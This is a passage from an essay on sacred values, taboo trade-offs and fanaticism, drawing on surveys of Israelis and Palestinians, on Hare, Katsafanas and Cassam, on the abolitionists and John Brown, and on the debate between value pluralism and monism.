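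The deals in the experiment were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence rather than votes on a deal. An absolutist who is less angry about a deal may still reject it. The researchers could assign deals at random but not convictions, so absolutists may have differed from their neighbors in other ways, such as how much they trusted the people making the offer.

Scott Atran, one of the researchers, has since built a larger theory on such findings. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes "devoted actors", whose identities have merged with their group's and who will fight for its sacred values against hopeless odds. Brain-imaging studies give this theory limited support. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019) studied supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. According to the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), this study and a similar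 one found less activity in regions associated with weighing costs and benefits when people said they would fight and die for sacred values than for other values. The review cautions that both studies chose participants for their extreme views. People also deliberate little over any choice they find easy, so a quick answer needn't mean that they rank one value above the others without limit.

### Changing the description

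The symbolic concession made the taboo trade-off more like a tragic one, because each side gave up something sacred. In a 2003 review of his research, Tetlock reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. A hospital that refuses an expensive transplant will provoke less anger by explaining which other patients it treated with the money than by saying the transplant cost too much.

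Baron and Leshner's participants could also usually resolve conflicts between things they held sacred. In one experiment, 52 people imagined that they were president of the United States and had to cut government programs, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When they had refused to cut either program in a pair, they usually still chose one or cut some of each, just as they did with less important programs. In about two thirds of these cases, they didn't think it would be immoral to cut either one. But they said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of these cases, compared with 12% for other pairs. This resembles the belief overkill that Baron later found in judgments about political candidates.

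Political leaders sometimes talk about sacred values in the same way. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) interviewed leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to compare their reactions with the public's. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologized for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men may have been bargaining, since each was asking the other side to go first, but both spoke as though talks were possible on some terms.

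A new description of a trade-off can correct a mistake in judgment or cause one. People who condemn Robert without considering the real patients whom a hospital could treat with the money have missed something that matters. But a company could call a profitable cut in safety "a difficult choice between lives and livelihoods", and the phrase might persuade people just as well.

### Ranking whole agreements

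Most of these studies asked people to judge one trade-off at a time. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) had people rank entire peace agreements, which gives more information about their priorities. They surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022, before the October 7 attack and the Gaza war. On each of eight issues, including settlements, holy sites, prisoners and water, an agreement either made a specified change or left things as they were, which gave 256 possible agreements. Each person ranked eight of them and then placed the status quo in the ranking.

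About 95% of Palestinians and 75% of Israelis preferred at least one agreement to the status quo. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change on average, and concluded that both sides would prefer 55 of the 256 agreements to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, a concession close to one that Ginges and colleagues had treated as taboo. The agreement with the largest joint gains combined recognition with freedom of movement, access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. It left settlement building and the status of Jerusalem unchanged.

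This is encouraging for negotiators, but it doesn't show that the absolutists had disappeared. A person who gave Jerusalem lexical priority could still rank all nine cards, by sorting them first by their terms on Jerusalem and using the other issues only to break ties. The researchers assumed that people could make trade-offs between issues, and their averages would hide a minority who could not. They also left out the right of return, the issue on which over 80% of the refugees in the earlier study were absolutists.

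Cavatorta and colleagues also cite research in Cyprus, where offers of benefits such as monetary compensation increased both Greek and Turkish Cypriots' support for a peace agreement. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since money also helped with participants who weren't absolutists. Whether an offer backfires across a population may depend on how many absolutists there are and how much influence they have.

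### When values conflict, people think harder

Tetlock proposed in 1986 that people reason in more complex ways about an issue when it sets two of their important values against each other. He called this the value pluralism model. Someone who ranks one value far above the other can easily settle the conflict by playing down the weaker value and exaggerating the stronger. This is harder for someone who ranks both high and about equally. She is more likely to admit that each side has a point and to work out when each value should give way.

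Tetlock asked students to rank a list of values and to write down their thoughts on policy questions, some of which set values such as freedom and national security against each other. Coders then scored each answer for how many considerations it recognized and how well it connected them. Answers were more complex when the question involved values that the student ranked high and close together. This correlation doesn't prove that the conflict caused the complexity, because people who enjoy complicated arguments may also be reluctant to rank one value far above another.

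On this model, an idolized value might simplify a person's thinking without making them less intelligent. The doctor may reason subtly about whether to tell a patient the truth, because she cares about both honesty and kindness. But she may hardly reason at all about whether to prolong his life, because her ranking of values has already settled that conflict. Her colleague therefore has reason to doubt that more argument will help.

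But complex reasoning isn't always better. In 1994, Tetlock and two colleagues applied the same scoring to American political figures from the years before the Civil War. Abolitionists and the strongest defenders of slavery both reasoned in simpler ways than the moderates, who would tolerate slavery in some places to preserve the Union. The abolitionists were right about slavery, while the moderates reasoned in more complex ways and accepted a terrible injustice. A psychologist who measured only complexity, or only willingness to trade, would have grouped the abolitionists with slavery's strongest defenders.

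### Refusals that people act on

Answers to a questionnaire don't always predict what people do. Baron and Leshner say that people who protect endangered species may still buy products that harm them, perhaps knowingly. They think the value may still be sincere, because someone who notices the inconsistency may feel guilty and keep the value. Surveys can therefore overstate how much people would give up for a value, and their actual choices can understate how much they think it deserves.

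The best evidence of strong commitment comes from people who accept terrible losses. Atran describes how in late May 1940, when prospects looked bleak and the evacuation from Dunkirk was not yet complete, Britain's War Cabinet decided not to negotiate with Germany under any circumstances. He thinks a commitment to the nation's core values best explains the decision, but he also considers the possibility that Britain refused because it had no reason to trust Germany to keep a bargain. If that was the reason, the refusal was a judgment about consequences, and a trustworthy offer might have changed it.

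Even people who would rather die than surrender show only that they value their cause above their own lives. They may still have limits, such as refusing to sacrifice their children or to poison a city's water. Their willingness to die also doesn't settle whether they are wrong. The British cabinet and a besieged band of fanatics could give the same answers to every question in these experiments, yet differ in what they were defending and how much they harmed other people.

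## Single-minded devotion and fanaticism

A person can put one value above everything else without endangering others. A hermit may give up comfort, company and health for prayer and harm nobody but himself. Other people kill for the thing they put first, and philosophers who call them fanatics disagree about whether they differ from the hermit in the value they chose, the way they hold it, or what they are willing to do for it.

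### Hare's consistent Nazi

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of his book *Freedom and Reason*, R. M. Hare (1963) asked how one could argue against people who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of their ideals. Quassim Cassam explains in *Fanaticism* that, for Hare, people have an interest in whatever they want, or need as a means to what they want. They have an ideal when they think some kind of thing, such as a certain kind of society, is pre-eminently good.

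Hare usually argued from consistency. He held that anyone who makes a moral judgment prescribes the same conduct for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, whichever position they themselves occupy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison him. He presumably won't accept this, so he can't sincerely make the judgment. The argument works even if B has no debts, because he would still have to agree to be imprisoned if he were ever in A's position.

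This argument works only because B wants to stay out of prison, and a fanatic may care more about his ideal than about what happens to him. Hare imagines a liberal asking a Nazi whether he would still want to exterminate all Jews if he found out he was a Jew himself. The fanatical Nazi replies that he would then deserve to be killed. He is consistent because he makes no exception for himself. Hare notes that the Nazi might even claim to be morally superior to an opponent who abandons a principle as soon as it would hurt him. Cassam adds that someone who tramples on others but would sacrifice nothing of his own is a bully rather than a fanatic.

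The doctor could also pass Hare's test, because she might honestly say that she would want the painful treatment for herself. That would clear her of hypocrisy, but her patient would be in just as much pain. Being willing to suffer for an ideal doesn't give anyone the right to impose that suffering on others.

Hare's liberal has ideals too, but he lets other people pursue theirs as long as they don't interfere with anyone else doing the same. The distinction between ideals and interests looks unstable, though, because the Nazi badly wants his ideal society and so has an interest in it by Hare's own definition.

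### Hare's second answer

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close the gap in his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that making a moral judgment requires imagining oneself in the position of everyone affected and giving all their preferences equal weight. An ideal counts only as a preference about how the world should be, and its weight depends on how many people share it and how strongly they feel. The Nazi therefore has to weigh his wish for a society without Jews against the wish of every Jew to live. Hare considers it a kind of egoism if the Nazi lets his own ideal override stronger or more widespread preferences.

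The Nazi can object that Hare has misdescribed his ideal, because he thinks racial purity would matter even if nobody wanted it. To answer him, Hare needs an independent reason for treating ideals as preferences, and he looked for one in the meanings of the words "ought" and "I". Many readers doubted that using these words could commit anyone to a particular form of utilitarianism.

Even if Hare was right about this, a large enough majority with strong enough feelings could outweigh a small minority's wish to live. Hare could avoid this by excluding preferences about how other people live, but in the book he left open which preferences should count. He also admitted that people can escape his argument by refusing to make moral judgments at all.

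Hare also changed his mind about what makes someone a fanatic. As Cassam points out, Hare assumed in his 1963 book that a fanatic's ideals are perverted, but wrote in 1981 that people can be fanatical about sound moral opinions, because fanaticism depends on their attitude to those opinions.

### Believers who harm nobody

Several Enlightenment philosophers had also looked for the fault in the fanatic's attitude. Katsafanas finds broadly the same account in John Locke, David Hume, the Earl of Shaftesbury and Immanuel Kant. On their view, a fanatic never wavers in his commitment to an ideal and refuses to examine it critically, because he thinks it has some authority beyond reason, such as a revelation from God. Kant distinguished fanaticism from enthusiasm, an excess of feeling. Katsafanas illustrates this with a football fan who riots after a match. Once calm, the fan will admit he got carried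 away, but a fanatic will insist he was right.

Katsafanas argues that this account also fits many peaceful people. Pope Francis called the revealed truths of his faith a "nonnegotiable" inheritance, yet he condemned violence and preached toleration. He may have meant only that nobody can reject these truths and remain a Catholic, but an equally gentle believer could refuse to question them at all. A Buddhist sage who seeks release from the self through an insight beyond ordinary reasoning fits the account even better. Kant regarded this kind of meditation as an extreme form of fanaticism, which Katsafanas takes as a sign that the account is wrong. Katsafanas calls people who fit it "true believers" and thinks most of them aren't fanatics.

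Strength of conviction doesn't distinguish fanatics from people with single-minded devotion either. Charles Freeman, who killed his daughter because he believed God had asked him to, seems to have changed his commitments according to what he had read or experienced in the previous few days. Many members of the Islamic State know very little about the ideals they fight for. A contemplative monk may be much more certain than any of them.

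Katsafanas wants to understand why some true believers become violent. Defining a fanatic simply as a true believer who is violent wouldn't explain this.

### What turns a believer into a fanatic

Katsafanas's explanation has four parts, beginning with a sacred value. According to *Philosophy of Devotion* (Katsafanas 2022), people hold a value sacred if they think it wrong to sacrifice that value for any amount of an ordinary one, think it wrong even to contemplate most such exchanges, and don't let their commitment depend on the outcome of any argument. The doctor meets the first condition but not the second, and a colleague with a good argument might still change her mind.

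Fanatics also have what Katsafanas, drawing on Nietzsche, calls a fragile self. They need to treat the value as sacred to hold their identity together, and having such a value may matter more to them than which value it is. Katsafanas compares this to a husband's belief that his wife is unfaithful. The belief may rest on evidence or on jealousy and could be true either way, but only a husband who relies on evidence would give it up if the evidence changed.

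Fanatics also see the value itself as fragile, because they think it loses its standing when other people don't accept it. But people can also want others to share a value for practical reasons. An environmentalist needs widespread support because she can't protect the environment alone. Katsafanas contrasts her with a man who opposes same-sex marriage although he doesn't expect it to reduce the number of traditional marriages. He fears that traditional marriage will become less sacred if the law calls other relationships marriages too. The Amish, however, have traditionally kept their own sacred values without needing the rest of society to honor them.

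Finally, fanatics identify with a group defined by its commitment to the value. They need not have met any of its members, who may live on another continent or have died long ago. Katsafanas includes group identification because someone with just the other three features might only grieve in private as the world abandoned his ideals.

Together, these features can turn a disagreement into a personal threat. If someone rejects the value, the fanatic feels that it has lost some standing, which endangers the group and therefore his own identity. He also sees little point in discussing it, since his commitment doesn't rest on an argument. He may then regard critics as enemies to defeat rather than people to persuade. Katsafanas says only that this disposes people to violence, since circumstances or other feelings may hold them back. Some values may also restrain them, because a person who sincerely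 held freedom from coercion sacred could hardly force it on anyone.

Some experiments support the link between threat and hostility. *Discordant knowing* (2024) reports nine studies with 3,277 participants. Researchers led people to think of one of their views as something they were certain of but most others considered wrong or unknowable. This made participants more aggressive in defending the view, more determined to remain ignorant, and more interested in joining extreme groups that shared it. A feeling of threat helped explain the effect.

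ISSEP's *Living on the Edge* describes research by Webber and colleagues (2018) on people's sense of their own importance. They surveyed captured Islamist militants in the Philippines and Tamil separatist fighters in Sri Lanka, and ran experiments with members of the American public. In the experiments, prompting people to think about a loss of personal significance strengthened their extreme beliefs but not their moderate ones. This fits the idea of a fragile self, though it doesn't show that anyone's identity would collapse without a sacred value.

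Neither line of research shows that people who feel this way are wrong. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town was also certain of something most of his neighbors rejected, and he had good reason to feel threatened.

### Why people want something to be devoted to

Katsafanas doesn't conclude that people should give up sacred values. He thinks many of us want to devote ourselves to something and only then look for a suitable cause. *Philosophy of Devotion* gives the examples of three London schoolgirls who joined ISIS in 2015 and of Julia Hill, who lived in a California redwood for 738 days to stop a company from cutting it down. Hill later said that people want "something worth giving our lives to". George Orwell noticed the same desire in 1940, when he warned that Hitler attracted followers by offering struggle and danger while other politicians offered a good time.

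These examples show that some people are drawn to devotion, but not how common the desire is. Katsafanas acknowledges another possible explanation, that these people thought their causes were worth the sacrifice.

Katsafanas begins his defense of sacred values with doubts about how people weigh their values. Someone may be sure that honesty and loyalty both matter but be unable to justify the exact weight she gives to each. Katsafanas thinks reasonable people can always find grounds for such doubts, and that anyone who takes them seriously may find that even her most important values no longer motivate her. Treating some values as closed to argument protects her from this. It can therefore be reasonable to hold some values sacred, even though we have no good justification for choosing any particular ones.

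This defense of having sacred values supports a nationalist as much as a conservationist, because devotion can make a life feel meaningful whether or not its object deserves it. Closing a value to argument also removes one of the main ways people discover that they have ranked it too high. Katsafanas recommends forms of devotion in which people can still admit that their commitments are optional or open to revision, but he considers this balance precarious.

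Devotion looks safer in a later paper, *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (Katsafanas, 2024). Katsafanas says that people are devoted to something if they are committed to it, no argument would dislodge the commitment, and they are disposed to keep it that way. They don't have to put it first. He says he could be devoted to philosophy and still readily set it aside to save a life or help a friend. Devotion of this kind isn't idolatry, because other goods can still take priority over its object.

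Katsafanas now says that an exaggerated sense of threat separates fanaticism from devotion. A devoted lover worries about real dangers to his beloved and makes sacrifices for her. His love starts to look pathological if he feels that she is diminished whenever someone doesn't see her as superior to everyone else. Similarly, a devoted environmentalist can accept that someone else has chosen to fight poverty, but a fanatical one can't admit that another cause might be equally worthy.

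### The abolitionists

The strongest objection to treating fanaticism as a vice comes from the campaign against slavery. Defenders of slavery often accused their opponents of fanaticism. John C. Calhoun told the US Senate in 1836 that abolitionists were waging a war of religious and political fanaticism. William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, had answered the same accusation in 1816. If caring about the suffering of others made him a fanatic, he said, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large".

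Wilberforce's reply shows how easily people misuse the word, but some critics say the abolitionists really were fanatics and needed to be. The political scientist Joel Olson argued in 2007 that zealotry is a strategy, not a character defect. Zealots divide people into friends and enemies and press everyone in between to choose a side. Olson's examples include the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who demanded immediate and unconditional emancipation. *The paradox of fanaticism* (2026) also rejects the view that fanaticism is merely irrational zeal, and treats it as a distinct logic of political articulation, roughly a way of forming political positions and alliances.

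Cassam replies that Garrison was a radical, not a fanatic. Radicals want sweeping and rapid change and will go outside the usual political channels to get it. On Cassam's account, fanatics have unwarranted contempt for other people's interests and ideals and will trample on them for the sake of perverted ideals of their own. They are also certain without good reason and regard every compromise as a betrayal.

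Garrison doesn't fit this description. He was a pacifist who admitted doubts about some of his opinions and invited discussion that might change his mind. He believed persuasion could awaken even a slaveholder's conscience, and he worked with people who disagreed with him as long as he didn't have to sacrifice his principles. The historian Aileen Kraditor thought his refusal to moderate his demands was partly tactical, since the more extreme a demand is, the more others must concede to meet it halfway.

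Cassam's distinction between rejecting some compromises and rejecting all of them comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a regime that doesn't treat human beings as human. A principled person refuses rotten compromises but accepts others, while a fanatic thinks every compromise is rotten. An abolitionist who refused to balance the interests of slaves against those of their owners wasn't a fanatic, because nobody has a duty to respect an interest in owning people. Cassam therefore rejects the view that single-mindedness is always a political sin. In Margalit's terms, the moderates in Philip Tetlock's study accepted a rotten compromise when they tolerated slavery to preserve the Union.

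### John Brown

The American abolitionist John Brown is a harder case. In 1856, he and his sons went to the homes of slavery supporters, dragged five men outside, questioned them about their views and killed them with swords. Three years later, he attacked the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. By Katsafanas's count, 18 people died in that raid. Brown believed that God had chosen him for this work, and many of his contemporaries thought he was mad.

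Cassam's definition doesn't cover Brown, whatever his state of mind, because there was nothing perverted about wanting to end slavery. Katsafanas finds this arbitrary. If two people think and behave the same way, he sees no reason to call only the one with the worse cause a fanatic. We use the same word for stubbornness in good and bad causes. Cassam could reply that ideals shape the attitudes of those who hold them, since nobody can be a Nazi without wanting to trample on others. He also allows for a weaker kind of fanaticism, in which people trample on others and sacrifice themselves for ideals that aren't perverted. Brown might be a fanatic in this weaker sense.

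The philosopher Heather Battaly holds that fanaticism can be good, bad or neutral. As Katsafanas explains her view, a fanatic is obsessive in her passion for something, her attention to it and her pursuit of it, at the expense of other things she strongly wants to do. The object of her fanaticism can be the abolition of slavery or a baseball team. Katsafanas objects that this definition would also include a starving person looking for food and a parent who lives entirely for a child. The definition also leaves out what fanatics do to other people, which is the main reason anyone worries about them.

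Battaly argues that where slavery is legal but determined people could end it, fanatical opposition to it may do more good than harm. Katsafanas agrees that it may, but thinks devotion without fanaticism could do as much good at less risk. He points to the French Revolution, which began as a fight for liberation and led to the Terror. He admits Battaly could reply that fanatics sometimes succeed where devoted people fail, but thinks she would have to show this. John Brown's career can't settle the question, because nobody knows how slavery would have ended without him.

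*Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory* (2025) gives another answer to arguments like Battaly's by claiming that circumstances change the worth of particular actions rather than of character traits. A person could then be right to stop listening to defenders of slavery even if closed-mindedness is always a vice. Similarly, we could praise what a fanatic did on one occasion without recommending that anyone become like him.

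Tanesini (2025), in *Affective polarization, wholeheartedness, and fanaticism*, challenges Katsafanas more directly. She describes fanatics as people who commit wholeheartedly to values they believe are in danger of becoming unintelligible. They choose these values based on their emotions or what others have told them, not through reflection. Tanesini argues that this isn't necessarily irrational or pathological, but it often goes wrong in practice because polarized groups spread emotions that don't fit the facts.

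Her argument about how people come to hold their values is persuasive. Someone who was horrified by a fugitive slave's story and became an abolitionist that day had good reason to, whether or not she stopped to reflect. But the two philosophers may partly mean different things by "fanatic." Katsafanas defines fanatics as people who see threats that aren't there, so if slavery really did threaten what an abolitionist valued, he would call her devoted.

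### The value, the attitude and the act

Garrison and Brown both wanted to end slavery, so that aim can't explain why one tried to persuade slaveholders and the other killed their supporters. But the aim still affects how we judge them, since Brown's case wouldn't seem difficult if he had killed the same five men to defend slavery.

A person's attitude toward criticism affects whether she can discover that she has gone too far. Garrison could learn from his critics because he listened to them. Someone who treats all criticism as an attack can't, and he is especially dangerous if his cause is bad. But tolerance doesn't prevent harm by itself. The doctor isn't a fanatic, but she has made an idol of prolonging life. She can have friendly discussions with colleagues who disagree with her and still order the treatment that causes her patient pain.

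The people at risk from someone's devotion have the most reason to care about what she refuses to do for her cause. If she won't kill or torture people for it, they have some protection even if she has chosen the wrong value or closed her mind to criticism. Her limits should be ones she could defend to the people her devotion harms. They can't simply be those of law or good manners, because laws protected slavery and polite society disliked hearing it condemned. Cassam's radicals break such rules all the time.

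It is hard to know how far Brown would have gone to end slavery. Katsafanas says that Brown turned to violence only because he saw no other hope of ending it. If Brown thought that some deaths were justified to free millions of people, he was making a trade-off, though he may have been wrong about what the killings would achieve. If he would have accepted any number of deaths for the slightest progress, he was subordinating everything else to his cause. On the day of his execution, he wrote that only blood would purge the country's crimes, which is compatible with either possibility.

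Devotion is admirable when its object deserves it, when the devotee can tolerate disagreement, and when she accepts limits on what she may do to others. Someone who fails only to tolerate disagreement may be unpleasant but harmless. A devotee who accepts no limits is dangerous even in a good cause, because she may be mistaken about what the cause requires.

The disagreement between Cassam and Katsafanas also affects how to respond to fanatics. If the fault lies in their ideals, the remedy is to change those ideals. Katsafanas thinks the remedy is to change their characters, which is harder, and on his account they are likely to take criticism of their ideals as another threat. The surveys of Israelis and Palestinians suggest that acknowledgment may sometimes work better, since symbolic concessions by the other side reduced absolutists' anger. But acknowledgment has limits too, because nobody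 could have reassured Hare's Nazi about his ideal of exterminating the Jews without betraying them.

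## What kind of error it is if values are many, or one

Philosophers who agree that the doctor has gone wrong may still disagree about what her mistake is. The answer depends on whether there are several basic values, only one, or none that exist independently of what people care about.

### What the doctor gets wrong on each theory

A pluralist can count comfort among the basic goods. On this view, the doctor misjudges comfort's standing when she subordinates it to length of life.

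Pluralism alone doesn't prove the doctor wrong, because someone can believe in several basic values and still rank them strictly. The philosopher W. D. Ross, a pluralist, did this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that virtue belongs to a higher order of value than pleasure, so that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. A pluralist who criticizes the doctor must therefore also claim that comfort should sometimes take priority over her other good.

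Monists accept that friendship, knowledge and health are good but deny that they are basic. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately matter, would say that days of life are valuable for what they usually contain. On this view, the doctor has mistaken a common source of value for the value itself, so she keeps adding days even when they contain mostly pain. A monist whose basic value is well-being would say that she has mistaken part of well-being for the whole.

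Monists can't make this complaint about someone who puts the correct value first. If pleasure were the only basic value, a hedonist who always put it first wouldn't be idolizing it, because nothing else would have an independent claim on him. A pluralist would reply that the hedonist rejects many real goods. So monists and pluralists can agree about the doctor but disagree about the hedonist.

It isn't always clear whether a theory names one value or several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "well-being" may name a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Someone who says that only well-being matters would still have to weigh these against one another, and could make an idol of any of them.

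Other monists hold that things are valuable because people desire them. On this theory, what an extra day is worth to the patient depends on what he would want, and the doctor's mistake is to replace his ranking with her own. If he would have wanted every minute regardless of the pain, the theory supports her. Most versions count only informed desires, since people can want something because they misunderstand it.

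Some philosophers deny that any values exist independently of human attitudes. They can still be pluralists or monists about what to care about. They can't say that the doctor has overlooked an objective fact, but they can look for incoherence in her attitudes. Her ranking is consistent in itself, as lexical rankings are, but it may clash with other attitudes she holds. Perhaps she would choose the gentler treatment for her own father. Or perhaps she would abandon the ranking on reflection, after sitting up all night with a patient in pain.

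This criticism fails if her attitudes are coherent and reflection doesn't change them. Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants above all to make others suffer, and Sharon Street, who thinks all value depends on attitudes, accepts that he would be making no mistake. People who care about his victims could still condemn and stop him. In practice, though, the criticism may apply to many people, since few who say that life comes first have considered how much pain they would impose to prolong a life by a single minute.

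### Berlin's warning about the champions of one value

Isaiah Berlin, the pluralist best known for warning against devotion to a single value, had seen some of its results. Born in Riga in 1909, he witnessed the Russian revolutions of 1917 as a child and met persecuted Soviet writers in 1945 and 1946. He also distrusted attempts to reduce everything to one kind of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he called this the "Ionian fallacy", and in 1950 he criticized philosophers who thought every meaningful statement must be translatable into a single favored type.

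Berlin applied the same suspicion to politics in *A Message to the 21st Century* (written in 1994, published in 2014), a short credo for a degree ceremony in Toronto. He blames the mass killings of the twentieth century less on fear, greed or tribal hatred than on the idea that the central questions of human life have one true answer. Anyone convinced of this, he says, must think any sacrifice is justified to reach the ideal society.

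He answers that the values most people have lived by don't all fit together. If people were wholly free, the wolves would be free to eat the sheep. Justice isn't fully compatible with mercy, and knowledge can conflict with happiness, as when someone learns they have an incurable disease. He then asks how to restrain the champions of one value or another, "each of whom tends to trample upon the rest". His only answer is compromise, such as trading some liberty for some equality, and he admits that this sounds too tame to inspire idealistic young people.

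This is too simple as history. Someone who believes in one true answer doesn't have to think it justifies every sacrifice, because the answer might itself limit what people may do. Jeremy Bentham, for example, thought pleasure was the only basic value, and he campaigned for legal and prison reform. A pluralist who ranked one value strictly above the others could sacrifice them just as thoroughly as a monist could. The danger Berlin describes comes from strict priority combined with certainty, and monism doesn't require either.

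Conflict between values doesn't refute monism either. In *Virtue and Practicality* (1980), Berlin says we can know without any evidence that nobody can have everything. He cites Machiavelli's view that a person can't both lead a Christian life and be effective in public life. But a hedonist who values two concerts only for the pleasure they give still can't attend both on the same evening. Pluralists need to show that some conflicts involve a kind of loss that monism can't explain.

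### The argument from regret

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker thought that regret reveals such a loss. Suppose a colleague of the doctor's chooses the gentler treatment, the patient dies a few days sooner, and a brother flying home arrives too late. The colleague may be sure he chose rightly and still regret the lost days.

Stocker argues that monism can't explain this. If the two treatments differed only in how much of one basic value they offered, then "the better option lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser." Someone who takes ten dollars when he could have had five has no reason to miss the five. The colleague does have something to miss, so Stocker concludes that time and comfort must be different values.

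Thomas Hurka replied in 1996 that monists can explain regret too. Suppose someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten units to another. She should give the ten, but she can reasonably regret that the first person gets nothing. Hurka adds that a basic value can come from different sources. If pleasure and knowledge both contribute to it, someone who chooses the option with more knowledge still loses some pleasure. Justin Klocksiem argued similarly in 2011 that only one kind of value is morally crucial but several distinct properties have it, so a person can lose something irreplaceable while gaining more value overall.

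Elinor Mason, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism, thinks Hurka's first reply shows that regret is reasonable, but not that it is moral regret. If only the total amount of pleasure matters morally, nothing of moral importance is lost when one person goes without so that another can have more. Mason calls the disagreement an impasse, which seems right, since it is hard to tell from the feeling alone whether a regret is moral.

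Regret also doesn't prove that two goods can't be compared. James Griffin points out that someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if she clearly prefers vanilla. She has lost something that more vanilla can't replace, but she had no difficulty choosing.

Pluralists also argue that different goods call for different responses. Elizabeth Anderson says that parents don't love an "aggregate child collective", in which more love for one child could make up for sacrificing another. She thinks a person should give each good its due. Christine Swanton likewise argues that people have reasons to protect, respect or nurture things besides how much value those things contain. Pluralists can therefore describe the doctor's error in another way: she treats life only as something to produce more of and forgets that people can also honor a life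 by letting it end gently.

Monists answer that their theory is simpler and deeper because it explains why so many different things are good. Patricia Marino objects that if there really are several basic values, an explanation that includes only one is false, however simple. The dispute therefore depends on whether monists can explain enough of ordinary moral experience, and neither side has won it. But both sides can agree that the colleague's patient lost something and that the doctor's patient would too.

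### Why not put one value first every time?

Pluralism seems to give the doctor a defense. She could say that time and comfort have no common measure, so nobody can show that any amount of comfort outweighs any amount of time. Her choice would then be as good as anyone else's, no matter how often she made it.

Political philosophers have raised the same problem for Berlin, who was a liberal. John Gray argued in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) that if basic values are incommensurable, liberals can't show that liberty generally deserves priority, so a society that ranked it lower might not be making a mistake. George Crowder also argued in 1994 that pluralism doesn't support liberalism, but in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he argued that it does, because people who take many values seriously have reason to want a society with room for many of them. Robert Talisse doubts both that pluralism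 supports liberalism and that the case for pluralism is strong.

The doctor's defense works only if no ranking of time and comfort is ever correct. Berlin's examples support a weaker claim, that no single ranking is correct in every case. Liberty and equality may have no fixed order, but it would still be wrong to let a factory owner lock the fire exits for the sake of his liberty, or to forbid people to choose their own friends for the sake of equality.

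Ruth Chang's work gives a reason to accept only the weaker claim. She argues that even if two values are generally incomparable, an excellent example of one is likely to be comparable with a very poor example of the other. A week without pain is an excellent example of comfort, and one more minute of agony is a very poor example of life. No unit measures both, but the week of comfort is plainly better. If the doctor would still choose the minute, she is wrong, even if many less extreme choices have no right answer.

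Her defense also fails in those less extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025, explains the main argument that such cases exist. It calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, which is a stronger claim than that they lack a common unit.

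Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinetist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be, so the two aren't equal either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It might apply to a choice between ten painful days and six comfortable ones if neither seems better and adding an hour to the ten days wouldn't make them the better choice.

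If so, the doctor's belief that the ten days are better is false, and a colleague who chose the six days would not be mistaken. The doctor sees the longer treatment as the only possible choice, but incommensurability might permit that choice and could never require it.

Philosophers disagree about whether it even permits her choice. Amartya Sen holds that an option is justified if no alternative is better, which would allow either treatment. A stricter theory requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative. If neither treatment meets that condition, neither choice is justified. Neither theory allows the doctor to say her colleague is wrong.

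Gray's point is more plausible about whole ways of life. A monastery and a busy port may each have goods that the other lacks, and perhaps neither is better overall. Someone who joins the monastery and puts prayer ahead of comfort and money for the rest of his life isn't necessarily making an idol of prayer. He would be making an idol of it if he thought no emergency outside the walls could justify missing a service. Gray doesn't think every way of life is acceptable. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he describes evils, such as torture and genocide, that are obstacles to almost any good life.

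Talisse's doubts are a useful warning that we can't work out how to choose among values just from the fact that there are many. But a critic of the doctor only has to argue directly for some cases in which comfort should take priority. That doesn't require deriving a political system, or even a complete ranking of values, from pluralism.

### One basic value and many aims

Monists have their own reasons to discourage a constant focus on one aim. Many of them distinguish a criterion of right action, which explains what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. A hedonist can believe that only pleasure matters and still advise people at parties to stop asking whether they are having fun. A doctor who thought that only her patients' well-being mattered might promote it best by keeping her promises and telling the truth without calculating the benefits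 each time.

Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, describes how a single aim can go wrong when people pursue it without such restraint. Holden Karnofsky is a prominent funder of effective altruism ("EA"), a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. To maximize something, he says, is to put everything else aside for it, "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X". (He compares this in passing to the worry that a powerful AI might pursue a goal that isn't quite the right one.)

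Effective altruists disagree about what the good is and have no reliable way to measure it, so they can't be sure they have the right goal. Some think the future would be better with more people in it, while others think almost the opposite. Karnofsky expects that someone who based every decision on one such goal would tend to be a bad friend, unwilling to do anything inconvenient for a friend in need, and a narrow thinker with no interest in subjects unrelated to the goal. He also worries that even if only a fifth of the movement concluded that deceiving people served the goal, the others might find honesty less worthwhile too.

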